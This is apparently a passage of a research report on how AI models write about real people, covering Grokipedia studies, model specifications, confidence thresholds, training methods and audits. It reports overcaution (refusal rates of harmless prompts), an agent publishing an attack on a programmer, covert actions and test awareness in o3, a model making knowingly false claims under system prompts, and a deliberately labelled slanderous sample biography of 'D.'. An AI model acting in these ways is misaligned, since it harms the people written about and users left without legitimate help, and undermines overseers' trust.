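Selection and proportion are harder to count, so one careful reader's report is useful. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checks two Grokipedia articles about himself. One merges him with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. The other is about the right man but runs to 5,600 words, compared with 700 on Wikipedia, and explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. Adair found 32 errors in this second article but classed only seven as entirely invented details. Both articles were labelled as fact-checked by Grok.

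Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's article, but he thought it emphasised trivial events and included no criticism of his work. Cautious volunteers who include only what they can easily source may miss what mattered most. Adair credits Grok with finding details in obscure corners of the internet. An editor could use Grok to look for facts, then check and arrange them.

### Measuring tone

In April 2019 Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law banning abortion once doctors can detect cardiac activity in the embryo. Wikipedia's sentence reports only the signing, while Grokipedia's begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The phrase may be true, but it presents the signing as an act of loyalty before the reader knows what the law does.

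*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) uses that pair of sentences to introduce a study of 1,614 current and former US politicians. For each sentence in their Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies, a text classifier estimated the probability that the writer supports conservatives and the probability that the writer supports liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republican biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. Of 590 Democratic biographies, 53% were further right on Grokipedia, and the average difference was close to zero.

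Party turned out to be a poor explanation. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the shift depended on the politician's ideology score, *s*, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to about 1 for the most conservative:

$$\text{shift}\approx 0.067+0.227\,s$$

A conservative with a score of 0.5 shifts right by about 0.18, a politician at −0.3 doesn't shift, and a strongly liberal politician at −0.6 shifts left by about 0.07. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of their supporters. They found no sign of extra bias towards Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent money, although their test could have missed a small effect.

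The classifier can't distinguish taking sides from describing a politician's positions, so a longer article with more about policy may look more partisan than it is. The ratio between the two sites was still close to two when their articles were similar in length, which partly answers that objection.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a second study, tested whether the articles were fair to their subjects. Four models were given a definition of neutrality and pairs of articles on 1,394 government members from around the world, and rated each article from strongly biased against the subject to strongly biased in favour. They judged 39% of Grokipedia's articles biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's, and more often found them too kind than too harsh. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral.

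These ratings are rough. Claude rated only a quarter of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral, and Vlahos and colleagues haven't compared the ratings with human judgments. Still, the models' ratings usually agreed on the direction of the bias. Grokipedia was more favorable than Wikipedia to politicians on the economic right but less favorable to those who support gay rights, which complicates the idea that it writes in the voice of each politician's supporters. Wikipedia favored politicians who support gay rights, so it isn't a neutral baseline either.

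Editors also have to update biographies when people die. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 Grokipedia pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after late April 2026. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the halt and found no changes to any article. According to the blogger Camestros Felapton (2026), in *Slopopedia lurches back*, Grokipedia did not show people who had died since April as dead until updates resumed around the end of September.

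Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, which found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more human editing. The increase was larger where the two articles differed more. Grokipedia may have improved some of these biographies as a result, but the increase alone doesn't show that, because the extra edits could have been corrections or arguments.

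### Obituaries written for clicks

Automated obituary sites publish faster and with less care. In Sophos' *Are Scammers Using AI to Enhance Fake Obituary Sites?*, researchers at the security company Secureworks describe how scammers watch Google's search trends for a burst of interest in someone who has just died. They publish a fake obituary within hours or days, while there is little else to read, and manipulate search results so that it ranks highly. Visitors may get fake virus warnings or unwanted software. KSL's *How scammers are using counterfeit obituaries to profit off deaths* reports that other sites earn money from advertisements, flower sales or fraudulent fundraisers.

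The family that KSL interviewed found several such obituaries of their relative. Some had his name right but gave wrong dates or places, or showed somebody else's photograph. Others seemed to borrow lines from other people's obituaries, and one praised "Love, positivity and community connections". Johnson's complaint about lives that nobody can tell apart applies to that phrase. The family also objected that the obituaries had appeared without their knowledge or consent.

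These reports show how the business works but not how common it is or how often the texts are wrong. CNET's investigation, *AI obituary pirates are exploiting our grief*, cites a broader estimate by the analytics company Ahrefs that nearly three in four web pages created in April 2025 contained AI-generated text. This gives some idea of the difficulty for search. If a model finds three obituaries that agree on a date, two of them may have copied an error from the third. It should look for the funeral home's own notice, a newspaper report that names whoever confirmed the death, or an official record.

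### Two lives of D.

Suppose a search finds a local newspaper's report of the accident, which quotes the police and a former apprentice of D.'s, and an older article about a staircase he built. It also finds the 1989 fine and a social media page with his daughter's name and job. A user asks for 60 words about him. This version breaks the conventions:

> D., a convicted thief and troubled joiner, tragically lost his life in 2024, reportedly after drinking. Haunted by his past, he threw himself into his work. "Wood never judges you," he liked to say. Beloved by all who knew him, D. brought passion and dedication to every project. He leaves a heartbroken daughter, Anna, who works at the primary school.

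This one keeps them:

> D., a joiner, died in a road accident in March 2024, aged 67, police said. He worked in the town for forty years and trained three apprentices. In 2011 he rebuilt the church hall staircase after a fire. One former apprentice told the local newspaper that D. measured everything twice and always finished late. He leaves a daughter.

| First version | Second version | Reason for the change |
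|---|---|---|
| "a convicted thief" | "a joiner" | A small, old fine shouldn't define him |
| "troubled" | Left out | It is a loaded label with no source |
| "tragically lost his life in 2024" | "died in a road accident in March 2024, aged 67" | Plain facts help readers identify the right man |
| "reportedly after drinking" | "police said" | Nobody reported any drinking |
| "Haunted by his past, he threw himself into his work" | "worked in the town for forty years and trained three apprentices" | Nobody recorded what he felt |
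| "Wood never judges you" | A paraphrase of what the apprentice told the newspaper | The quotation is invented |
| "Beloved by all who knew him" | "always finished late" | A small fault with a source describes him better than praise without one |
| "passion and dedication to every project" | "rebuilt the staircase in its church hall after a fire" | The first phrase would fit almost anyone |
| "a heartbroken daughter, Anna, who works at the primary school" | "a daughter" | She is a private person, and nobody asked her how she feels |

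Checking facts would not fix the first version, because D. did have a conviction and his daughter does work at the school. If she were the user and wanted the text for his funeral, the model could add her name and let her decide whether to mention that he always finished late.

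## Writing the norms into a model's rules and training

A good editor could teach a trainee to write the second account of D.'s life instead of the first by marking up a few drafts, but a developer has to write the guidance in advance, for subjects nobody at the company has heard of, and then train the model to follow it. The written guidance is called a model specification. It states how the developer's models should behave, and the developer uses it in training or evaluation.

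### What developers have published

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's specification for its Claude models, lists helping someone "make defamatory claims about real people" among the things Claude should avoid. It also warns against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms and against adding needless caveats, and it says that being unhelpful is never trivially "safe".

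They generally prefer cultivating a model's judgment to giving it strict rules. They use rules where mistakes would do severe harm, where judgment may be unreliable, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Accusations of crime meet all three conditions, since a false one can ruin someone, a model's confidence in what it says about obscure people is unreliable, and users with a grudge will push for the answer they want. Judgment is better suited to questions such as how much space a lawsuit should get in a surgeon's biography.

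OpenAI (2025) relies more on rules. Its Model Spec of October 2025 gives each instruction a level of authority. Root rules are the highest level, and nobody can override them in a conversation. The lower levels, in descending order, are rules that only OpenAI can change, instructions from developers who build on its models, instructions from users, and guidelines that context can override.

OpenAI's privacy rule is at the root level. A model must refuse any request for someone's private or sensitive details, even when they are available online. For public figures, it can give information that is generally public and unlikely to do harm. A user in Toronto can therefore get the mayor's office phone number but not her personal one, and OpenAI also counts refusing to give the office number as a violation. The model should cite sources for personal data when possible.

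The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is weaker, because a user can switch it off. In one example in the Spec, a short, balding professor asks for jokes at his own expense and the model writes them. The Spec also mentions the danger of spreading inaccurate and damaging information about a person, but it offers only general remedies, such as avoiding errors and expressing uncertainty. It has no rule that an accusation needs a source or that an old conviction may be irrelevant.

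In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as including attention to the people affected and respect for relevant professional norms. When a model writes about someone's life, those could be the norms of journalists and biographers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the old and new versions similar in practice, although the new one puts more emphasis on private personal information in explaining what root rules are for.

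Google, Meta and xAI have published rules mainly for people who use their models. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bars people from using personal data without legally required consent and from impersonating someone to deceive. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary and artistic purposes. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 3 models forbids users from generating defamatory content, and xAI's forbids them from violating a person's privacy or publicity rights. Such policies let a company suspend a user who asks for lies about a neighbour, but they do little to protect the neighbour when a model invents false claims in answer to an innocent question.

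xAI also publishes Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In July 2025 one of them encouraged politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". xAI deleted the line within days, after Grok had posted praise of Hitler.

| Document | Rule about real people | The dead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude should avoid helping with defamatory claims | No specific rule |
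| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | The model must withhold private or sensitive information | The privacy rule doesn't mention them |
| Google's prohibited use policy | Users may not impersonate someone to deceive | The impersonation rule covers people "living or dead" |
| Meta's Llama 3 policy | Users may not generate defamatory content | No specific rule |
| xAI's acceptable use policy | Users may not violate privacy or publicity rights | No specific rule |

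Rules about honesty fill part of this gap, because an invented fraud conviction for D. is false whether he is alive or dead. They don't stop a model from revealing a true secret or writing in a cruel tone. The word "defamatory" is also a poor guide, because in most common-law countries a lie about a dead person is not defamation. And if "people" in OpenAI's privacy rule means only the living, the rule stops protecting a man's medical history when he dies.

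### A draft set of rules

The norms from law, journalism and biography fit into eight rules:

1. Work out who the subject is before writing. Attach a fact to them only if its source matches them on something besides the name.
2. Never accuse a real person of a crime or serious misconduct without a source, retrieved or supplied in this conversation, that makes the accusation about that person. Report the stage the case reached, including any acquittal or pardon.
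3. For every other claim, require more confidence the more harm an error would do. Otherwise leave the claim out or say that you don't know.
4. Include a true but damaging or private fact only if it bears on the request or is too important to the life to omit. Never deny a fact you have left out.
5. Give each part of the life space according to its importance, and not according to how much text exists about it.
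6. Use plain words. Don't invent quotations, thoughts or feelings, and label fiction inside the text.
7. Follow the same rules for the dead. Respect a dead person's known wish for privacy unless there is a good reason not to, and spare grieving relatives details that serve no purpose.
8. Get a person's approval before publishing an account or sending it to anyone outside the conversation.

If OpenAI adopted this list, the rule on accusations should go at the root level, where no user could override it. Most of the others should be defaults that users can change, because a daughter writing a eulogy may want a warm and lopsided portrait, and she is entitled to one. Keeping the root level small would also reduce conflicts between root rules. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model should do nothing when two root rules conflict, and getting no answer is also a bad result for someone checking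 a false rumour.

### When the rules collide

Satire describes people doing things they never did, so a strict ban on unsourced accusations would prohibit it. The rule should depend on whether a reader could believe the claim. A model can write that a mayor sold the river to a consortium of geese, but it should not write a realistic news report in which the mayor takes £20,000 from a builder, even under the heading "satire".

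A memoir about a violent father is a harder case. The user has no court document because nobody called the police, but she is a witness, and her account counts as a source supplied in the conversation. A model that demanded documents would keep most people who grew up as she did from telling their stories. The model can help her describe, in her own voice, what she saw and remembers. It should not add a beating she didn't mention, diagnose her father as a psychopath, or turn "he hit me" into "he was convicted of assault". OpenAI applies a similar limit when users provide sensitive text and ask a model to edit or translate it. The model may rework that text but may not add new sensitive material.

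If a woman writing a memoir asks the model for an encyclopedia entry on her father, the memoir's claims about him need an outside source, because encyclopedia readers will take them as established. If he is alive and she plans to publish the memoir, the model can mention that a lawyer should read it first.

Suppose a historian asks why a named woman, never famous, entered an asylum in 1921. OpenAI's 2025 rules allow no exception for historical purposes when the request is for sensitive personal data. If those rules cover the dead, a literal reading would require a refusal even if the hospital's archive had put her file online, though the historian could still paste in the file and ask for a summary. The draft rules give a better result, because the diagnosis bears directly on the question and a century has passed. The answer shouldn't depend on whether the user is a historian, since anyone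 can claim to be one. The model can instead consider what information the task requires, since a biography of the woman needs her name but a study of admissions in 1921 probably doesn't.

Agents can do more harm because they can publish what they write. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which published an article attacking the programmer Scott Shambaugh, gives its subject no chance to object before strangers read it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company told its agents to stay within an agreed scope, prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. A blog post is hard to reverse, since other people can copy it within minutes. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version moved the section on side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can waive it. This makes a root-level rule on accusations more important, because an operator who tells an agent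 to publish whatever it likes has waived the approval step without the consent of the person the agent writes about.

The new version also has a root rule that a model should treat its side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without that rule, an agent might post a false accusation on a live website because it believed nobody would read it.

Openness can conflict with privacy too. Under the 2025 Spec, when a local law forces a model to omit something, the model must tell the user what type of information it has removed and why. This is a good protection against secret censorship, but if a court ordered a developer to stop linking a private person to an old conviction, telling users that the model had removed information about a criminal record would defeat the order. A general notice that some results about private people may be incomplete, shown whether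 or not the model has found anything, would reveal less.

Users can also build an accusation into a question, such as "Why did D. go to prison for fraud?" when D. never committed fraud. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Here, the model should first correct the mistake by saying that it found no report of D. going to prison. If it goes straight to possible motives, it implies that he committed fraud.

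### How sure a model has to be

The rule on confidence needs a number. Suppose that a true claim is worth *b* to the reader, a false one does harm *c*, and leaving the claim out is worth zero. If the model is right with probability *p*, the expected value of making the claim is

$$p\,b-(1-p)\,c$$

This is positive only when

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

In this example, *b* is 1. For a harmless detail, such as the year D. rebuilt a staircase, *c* might also be 1, and the model should include the detail if it is more than 50% sure. For an accusation with *c* at 19, the model needs to be more than 95% sure. If it is 70% sure of both, then on average it gains 0.4 by giving the year and loses 5 by making the accusation.

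A *c* of 19, which implies a 95% threshold, may be too low. If a model made every accusation at exactly 95% confidence, 50 in every thousand would be false, and few newspapers would accept that. Raising the threshold to 99% implies a *c* of 99 and still leaves ten false accusations per thousand. The choice is harder because the user gets the benefit and somebody else suffers the harm. A developer that tunes its model only on user satisfaction will therefore set *c* too low, and it won't see the mistake in its own data.

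The formula also shows why a source alone is not enough. Suppose the model finds a report of a fraud trial. It is 90% sure that the defendant is the person the user asked about, 98% sure that it has read the report correctly, and 99% sure that the report is right. If these are independent, the chance that the accusation is true is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 87%, which is below the 95% threshold. To reach it, the model would have to be about 98% sure of the identity. With D. and his namesake, finding an age or an address will help more than finding another report of the same trial.

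Kalai and colleagues propose scoring tests with the same arithmetic. Each question comes with a stated confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. That penalty is one point at a target of 50% and 19 points at 95%. If *b* is 1 and *c* is the penalty, the threshold equals *t*. Under the usual scoring, errors carry no penalty, so the threshold is zero and a model does best by always guessing.

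"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends adding confidence targets, which set how sure a model should be before it answers, to the main tests that models already compete on. A separate hallucination test would not outweigh the dozens of others that reward guessing. The paper gives each question a single target, but an account of a person needs several, because the same paragraph may contain both a birthplace and an allegation.

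Figures that OpenAI published with the paper in September 2025 show how much a model's abstention rate can change. On a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. If an error loses 19 points, the scores are −1,401 and −472. Never answering would score zero, so even the more cautious model guessed far too often for questions as sensitive as accusations.

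These calculations assume that the model can estimate *p*. In Brzezinka's tests, the Bielik models invented achievements for athletes they recognised, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. The rule on accusations therefore requires a source as well as confidence.

Withholding a true warning can also harm the reader. If that harm is *s*, the threshold falls to *c*/(*b* + *c* + *s*). With *b* at 1, *c* at 19 and *s* at 5, it drops from 95% to 76%. A parent choosing a childminder might prefer the lower threshold, but about one in four borderline accusations would be false. The model can avoid this trade-off by telling the parent how to get an official background check.

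No level of confidence makes a fact relevant. The piano teacher from the start of this report really did spend a month in a clinic. Let *d* be the harm that a claim does to its subject even when it is true. The expected value becomes

$$p\,(b-d)-(1-p)\,c$$

If *d* is larger than *b*, this is negative even when *p* is 1. For a parent who asked about the teacher's qualifications, *b* is close to zero and *d* is not, so the model should leave the clinic out. It makes sense to test relevance before verifying anything, because a system that verifies everything first spends effort on the clinic and may then mention it just because it was verified.

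### From written rules to behaviour

Publishing a rule does not make a model follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a public framework for behaviour and partly as a target to train toward and evaluate against. Askell and colleagues likewise accept that Claude will not always live up to its constitution. Developers usually combine several training methods to bring a model's behaviour closer to its written rules.

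The simplest method is to show the model written examples. A person or a stronger model writes requests about real or invented people, along with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. The examples must include hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do when a decision is hard. Learning to refuse to give out a stranger's home address does little to help a model decide whether D.'s fine belongs in a history of local crime.

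Training examples can also teach a model to invent facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on answers containing facts they didn't already know became more likely to invent other facts. If the training set contains a confident biography of an obscure joiner without source passages, the model may learn to write just as confidently about other obscure joiners. Such examples should include source documents or an answer that admits ignorance.

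In preference training, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* so that

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But a rater who has never heard of D. can't tell which of two biographies is true, and may pick the more vivid one.

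*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) replaced human raters with an automated check. The model wrote several biographies of the same person, and software split each into single checkable claims and compared them with Wikipedia. The biographies were then paired, and the one in each pair with the larger share of supported claims was marked as preferred. A small Llama 2 model trained on these pairs made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies than Meta's own chat version. This result comes from an old model and covers only people who have Wikipedia pages.

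Critique and revision needs fewer human judgments. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a model drafted an answer, criticised it against a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote it. After several rounds, the developers trained the model on the rewritten answers. They then had a model compare pairs of answers against the principles and used its choices for preference training. With the draft rules as principles, a model could replace "convicted thief", which gives a small fine too much weight, with "joiner". It would be less likely to correct a false date, because the model that made the mistake is also the one checking the answer.

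A model can also learn the rules themselves and reason about them before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts by giving a model a request and the relevant part of the specification. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and another model, which also has the specification, filters out poor responses. Training then removes the specification from the remaining examples, so the model has to recall the rules. In a further stage, the model practises on new requests, and a grader with access to the rules scores the results.

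This method can have large effects. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used it to train models not to take covert actions, such as hiding what they had done from their users. The o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a set of test scenarios. But the models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the drop. Nobody has published a comparable result for rules about biographies.

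Reinforcement learning with a rubric turns the rules into a marking scheme. For each request, the model writes several answers, a grading model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. A rubric for the 60-word life of D. might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the reader who D. was and what he did | +3 |
| Identifies him by something besides his name | +2 |
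| Implies wrongdoing without a source | −19 |
| Invents a quotation or a feeling | −5 |
| Mentions the 1989 fine | −3 |
| Names his daughter without a reason | −2 |

The bad version from the section on biographers, with its invented drinking and saying, scores −24, and the good version scores 5. A refusal scores zero, so the model learns that refusing is better than slander but worse than a decent biography. Without the two positive criteria, refusal would tie for the best score, and the model would soon stop writing about anybody.

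*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of training on medical questions. The training improved results by up to about 30% over having the grader give a single overall mark. *TruthRL* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler scheme of one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and minus one for an error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. This reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

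Finally, a system can check an answer before the user sees it by splitting the draft into individual claims, looking for a passage that supports each one, and deleting or rewriting those without support. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2023) tried a version without outside sources. The model drafted a biography, wrote questions to test its claims, answered them without looking at the draft, and then revised. The share of supported claims rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, though the biographies contained fewer facts. The check can be stricter with retrieved documents, but it still doesn't catch an answer that gives some facts unfair weight.

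For writing about real people, it is probably most useful to combine a training rubric that rewards proportion and abstention with a strict check of the sources for any accusation before the text is displayed. Training affects tone and the choice of what to include, which claim checkers don't assess. The source check catches unsupported accusations that training failed to prevent, and a developer can make it stricter in an afternoon without retraining the model.

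### What caution costs

Models trained to avoid harm often refuse harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, including questions about historical events and public information. Llama 2, running with Meta's standard instructions, fully refused 38% and partly refused another 22%. Newer models do much better on such prompts, but refusals about real people have persisted. In March 2025 TechCrunch found that Gemini, which Google had restricted on political topics, sometimes refused to say who the US president was.

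How a model declines also matters. In September 2025 OpenAI changed its guidance from refusal to "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. If a user asks whether a school board candidate has been in prison, the model could report the candidate's public record and add that it found no reliable account of a conviction. That protects the candidate better than "I can't discuss individuals", which a suspicious reader may take as a yes.

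Askell and colleagues give another reason to avoid blunt rules. They report that training a model on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. For example, a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might teach the model that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping the person it is talking to. Making a model attach "I cannot verify this" to every sentence about a named person could have the same effect. Readers would also stop noticing the warning in the few places where it mattered.

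Sanitised history is harder to detect than refusal, because the user still gets a fluent answer. If most of the training examples show a model deleting crimes and scandals, it may learn that biographies should be kind. Its biography of a colonial governor would then list the railways but omit a massacre. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions, which should counteract this, but general encouragement may not outweigh thousands of specific examples. The training set needs examples in which the correct answer is damning, and the rubric should deduct points for omitting the massacre, just as it does for including D.'s fine.

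These methods also tend to protect famous people best. Tian and colleagues could train on biographies because Wikipedia had entries to check them against. A developer that tests its model on presidents and actors will find and fix errors about them. Famous people also have lawyers and large audiences, so companies hear about their complaints, and a quick fix such as a filter on one name helps only the person who complained. The privacy exception for public figures works in the opposite direction, since models may disclose more about them. Overall, models give fuller and more accurate accounts of famous people than of little-known people, about whom they guess or refuse to answer.

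Developers can train a model on invented people and on little-known real people who have agreed to take part, with a folder of documents about each person. They can then check every claim the model makes against the folder. Some folders can include the conviction of someone else with the same name, to see whether the model confuses the two. Before release, developers can also compare the model's error and refusal rates for famous and obscure people. Some extra refusals for obscure people are reasonable, because the model knows less about them. But a model that has learned to avoid private people altogether can't help someone check a false rumour about one.

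## Auditing accounts of people at scale

A developer that has trained a model on such rules still needs to find out how often the model breaks them. Nobody can read every answer, so an auditor from the developer or an outside group asks the model about a sample of people and grades the answers. The result depends heavily on which people are in the sample and on who or what grades the answers.

### Choosing the subjects

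Models are most accurate about celebrities, so an auditor should sample several groups separately and publish a result for each. In a combined score, good answers about senators could obscure bad answers about carpenters.

| Group | Where to find subjects | Faults to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Wikidata, sorted by fame | Outdated facts, unfair weight |
| Private people | Volunteers who supply a record of their own lives | Invention, needless disclosure |
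| Recently dead | Death notices confirmed with a funeral home | Treating them as alive, guessing the cause of death |
| Long dead | Biographical dictionaries | Invented quotations and motives |
| People with convictions | Court judgments for well-known crimes, invented files for minor ones | Wrong outcome, irrelevant mention |
| Crime victims | Invented files | Blame, an irrelevant past |
| Namesakes | Pairs of people in public records | Conflation |
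| Invented names | Made-up names that a search doesn't find | A biography of nobody |

To compare famous and obscure people, an auditor needs a measure of fame. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* scored each scientist's fame from the length of their Wikipedia page, its page views and its external links. An auditor can use a similar score to draw equal numbers of people from the top, middle and bottom of the list.

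Invented names work best as tests when they look ordinary, because a familiar first name and surname make a harder test than a string of odd syllables. To test software that detects hallucinations, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) took the names of 2,000 people in a model's training data and changed the middle names, which produced people who weren't in the data.

### Asking the questions

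A model that writes a careful biography of D. may be less careful when he comes up in passing. An auditor should therefore test each person with several prompts, such as a request for a short biography, a direct question about a criminal record, a task in which the person is a minor figure, and a question with a false premise ("Why did D. go to prison?"). Each prompt should be run several times, with search on and off, because the answers vary.

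False premises matter because even strong models accept them. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models on more than 60,000 terms and entities that don't exist. Average hallucination rates reached 86.7% in some cases, and even the leading models often failed to abstain, especially when the prompt was worded as if the item existed. The invented items came from many fields, so the figures don't apply directly to people.

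The instructions a business adds to a model can also change an audit's result. Anthropic reports in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often follows system prompts to make knowingly false claims. An audit that finds no problems in the model alone is therefore weak evidence that a gossip site running on it has none.

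### The Apertus test

Apertus 1.5 is an open model from a group of Swiss research institutions. Its technical report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026), includes a pre-release test called "Private Person Defamation". In one of the test's two cases, a two-stage prompt led the model towards a lawsuit that had never happened. In the other, the danger was a biography with enough correct detail to identify a private person but with errors about their life. Such a biography can do more damage than pure invention, since a reader who recognises the true parts has a reason to believe the rest.

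The testers worked by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic script. They included Serbian because many people in Switzerland use it and there is comparatively little Serbian text to train on. Results varied a lot between languages and names. The models refused most requests for a biography, and otherwise produced disclaimers or text that nobody could reasonably connect to a real person. They almost always rejected the false lawsuit, except in Serbian. In a separate test of harmful health advice, they also warned users consistently in every language but Serbian, so the weakness probably isn't specific to accounts of people. The team released the models anyway, arguing that they improved on other common open models.

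Xu and colleagues don't give counts, so a reader can't tell whether "quasi-universal" rejection means 19 answers out of 20 or 199 out of 200. The refusals are also hard to interpret. On a benchmark of prompts that sound harmful but mostly aren't, the finished smaller model refused 81.5% and the larger one 67.6%, compared with about 3% at an early stage in training. Although some of those prompts deserve a refusal, a model that refuses this readily can pass a defamation test without learning anything about fairness to people. An auditor should mix in legitimate questions about the same subjects and count refusals of those as failures.

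### From a biography to a score

If the model does answer, the auditor has to grade a paragraph that is probably part true and part false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of splitting the text into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement, and later tests have built on it. Grading whole sentences would be too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences at the time mixed supported and unsupported information.

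Let *A* be the set of atomic claims in an answer *y*, and *C* a source the auditor trusts, such as Wikipedia. The score of the answer is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb{1}[\,C\text{ supports }a\,]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. If a biography of D. contains 20 claims and the source supports 17, it scores 85%. A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it answered. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

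Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, then paid freelancers to correct the list of claims taken from each biography and check each claim. InstructGPT scored 42.5% for accuracy, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least. PerplexityAI's score also fell by half for the least-mentioned people, even though it used search. All three systems were less accurate later in a biography. These models are long out of date and their scores are only of historical interest, but the drop for little-known people fits later evidence on why models invent facts.

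Weighting every claim equally is a serious problem in an audit of accounts of people. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims on average, and one with 34 true claims and an invented conviction would score 97%. An auditor should therefore weight errors by severity, as in the training rubric for D.'s life, and report the number of invented crimes separately, because any average can hide them.

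FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are right. It doesn't measure recall, the share of important facts that the answer includes, so an answer that says only "D. was a joiner" scores 100% if that is true. The method also leaves out prompts the model declined to answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, doesn't measure recall automatically either. To measure recall for volunteers and invented people, an auditor can list in advance the five or six facts that any fair short biography should contain, then count how many appear.

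The method can fail completely when a text conflates people who share a name, because each claim may be true of one of them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) added a step in which a model groups the claims by distinguishable person before checking them. If the sorting works, the claims in a biography of D. that includes his namesake's fraud trial fall into two groups, and the auditor can see that the text describes two men.

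How an auditor splits an answer into claims also affects the score. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) used two extractors on answers from the same models. On GPT-5.5's answers, one found 12 claims on average and the other about 34. Auditors who use different extractors can't compare percentages, because the same invented crime will be a different share of each total.

### PersonQA and later system cards

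Short questions avoid the splitting problem. PersonQA is OpenAI's set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. The system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, April 2025) reports how often each model answered these questions correctly and how often it hallucinated. If both figures are shares of all the questions, the remainder is roughly how often the model gave no definite answer.

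| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Hallucinated, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI pointed out that o3 makes more claims than the older o1, and so gets more right and more wrong, and that smaller models such as o4-mini know less. This explains part of the change. On the same reading of the figures, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more correct answers and 17 more hallucinations. When the question is whether somebody has a criminal record, the extra correct answers don't justify the extra hallucinations.

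Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, could find no further details of the test. Without the questions, outsiders can't rerun it or check whether it covers obscure people.

Recall and restraint need separate scores. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of general factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often a model admits ignorance instead of answering wrongly. A developer that published only the recall score would mislead readers about how the model treats people it knows little about.

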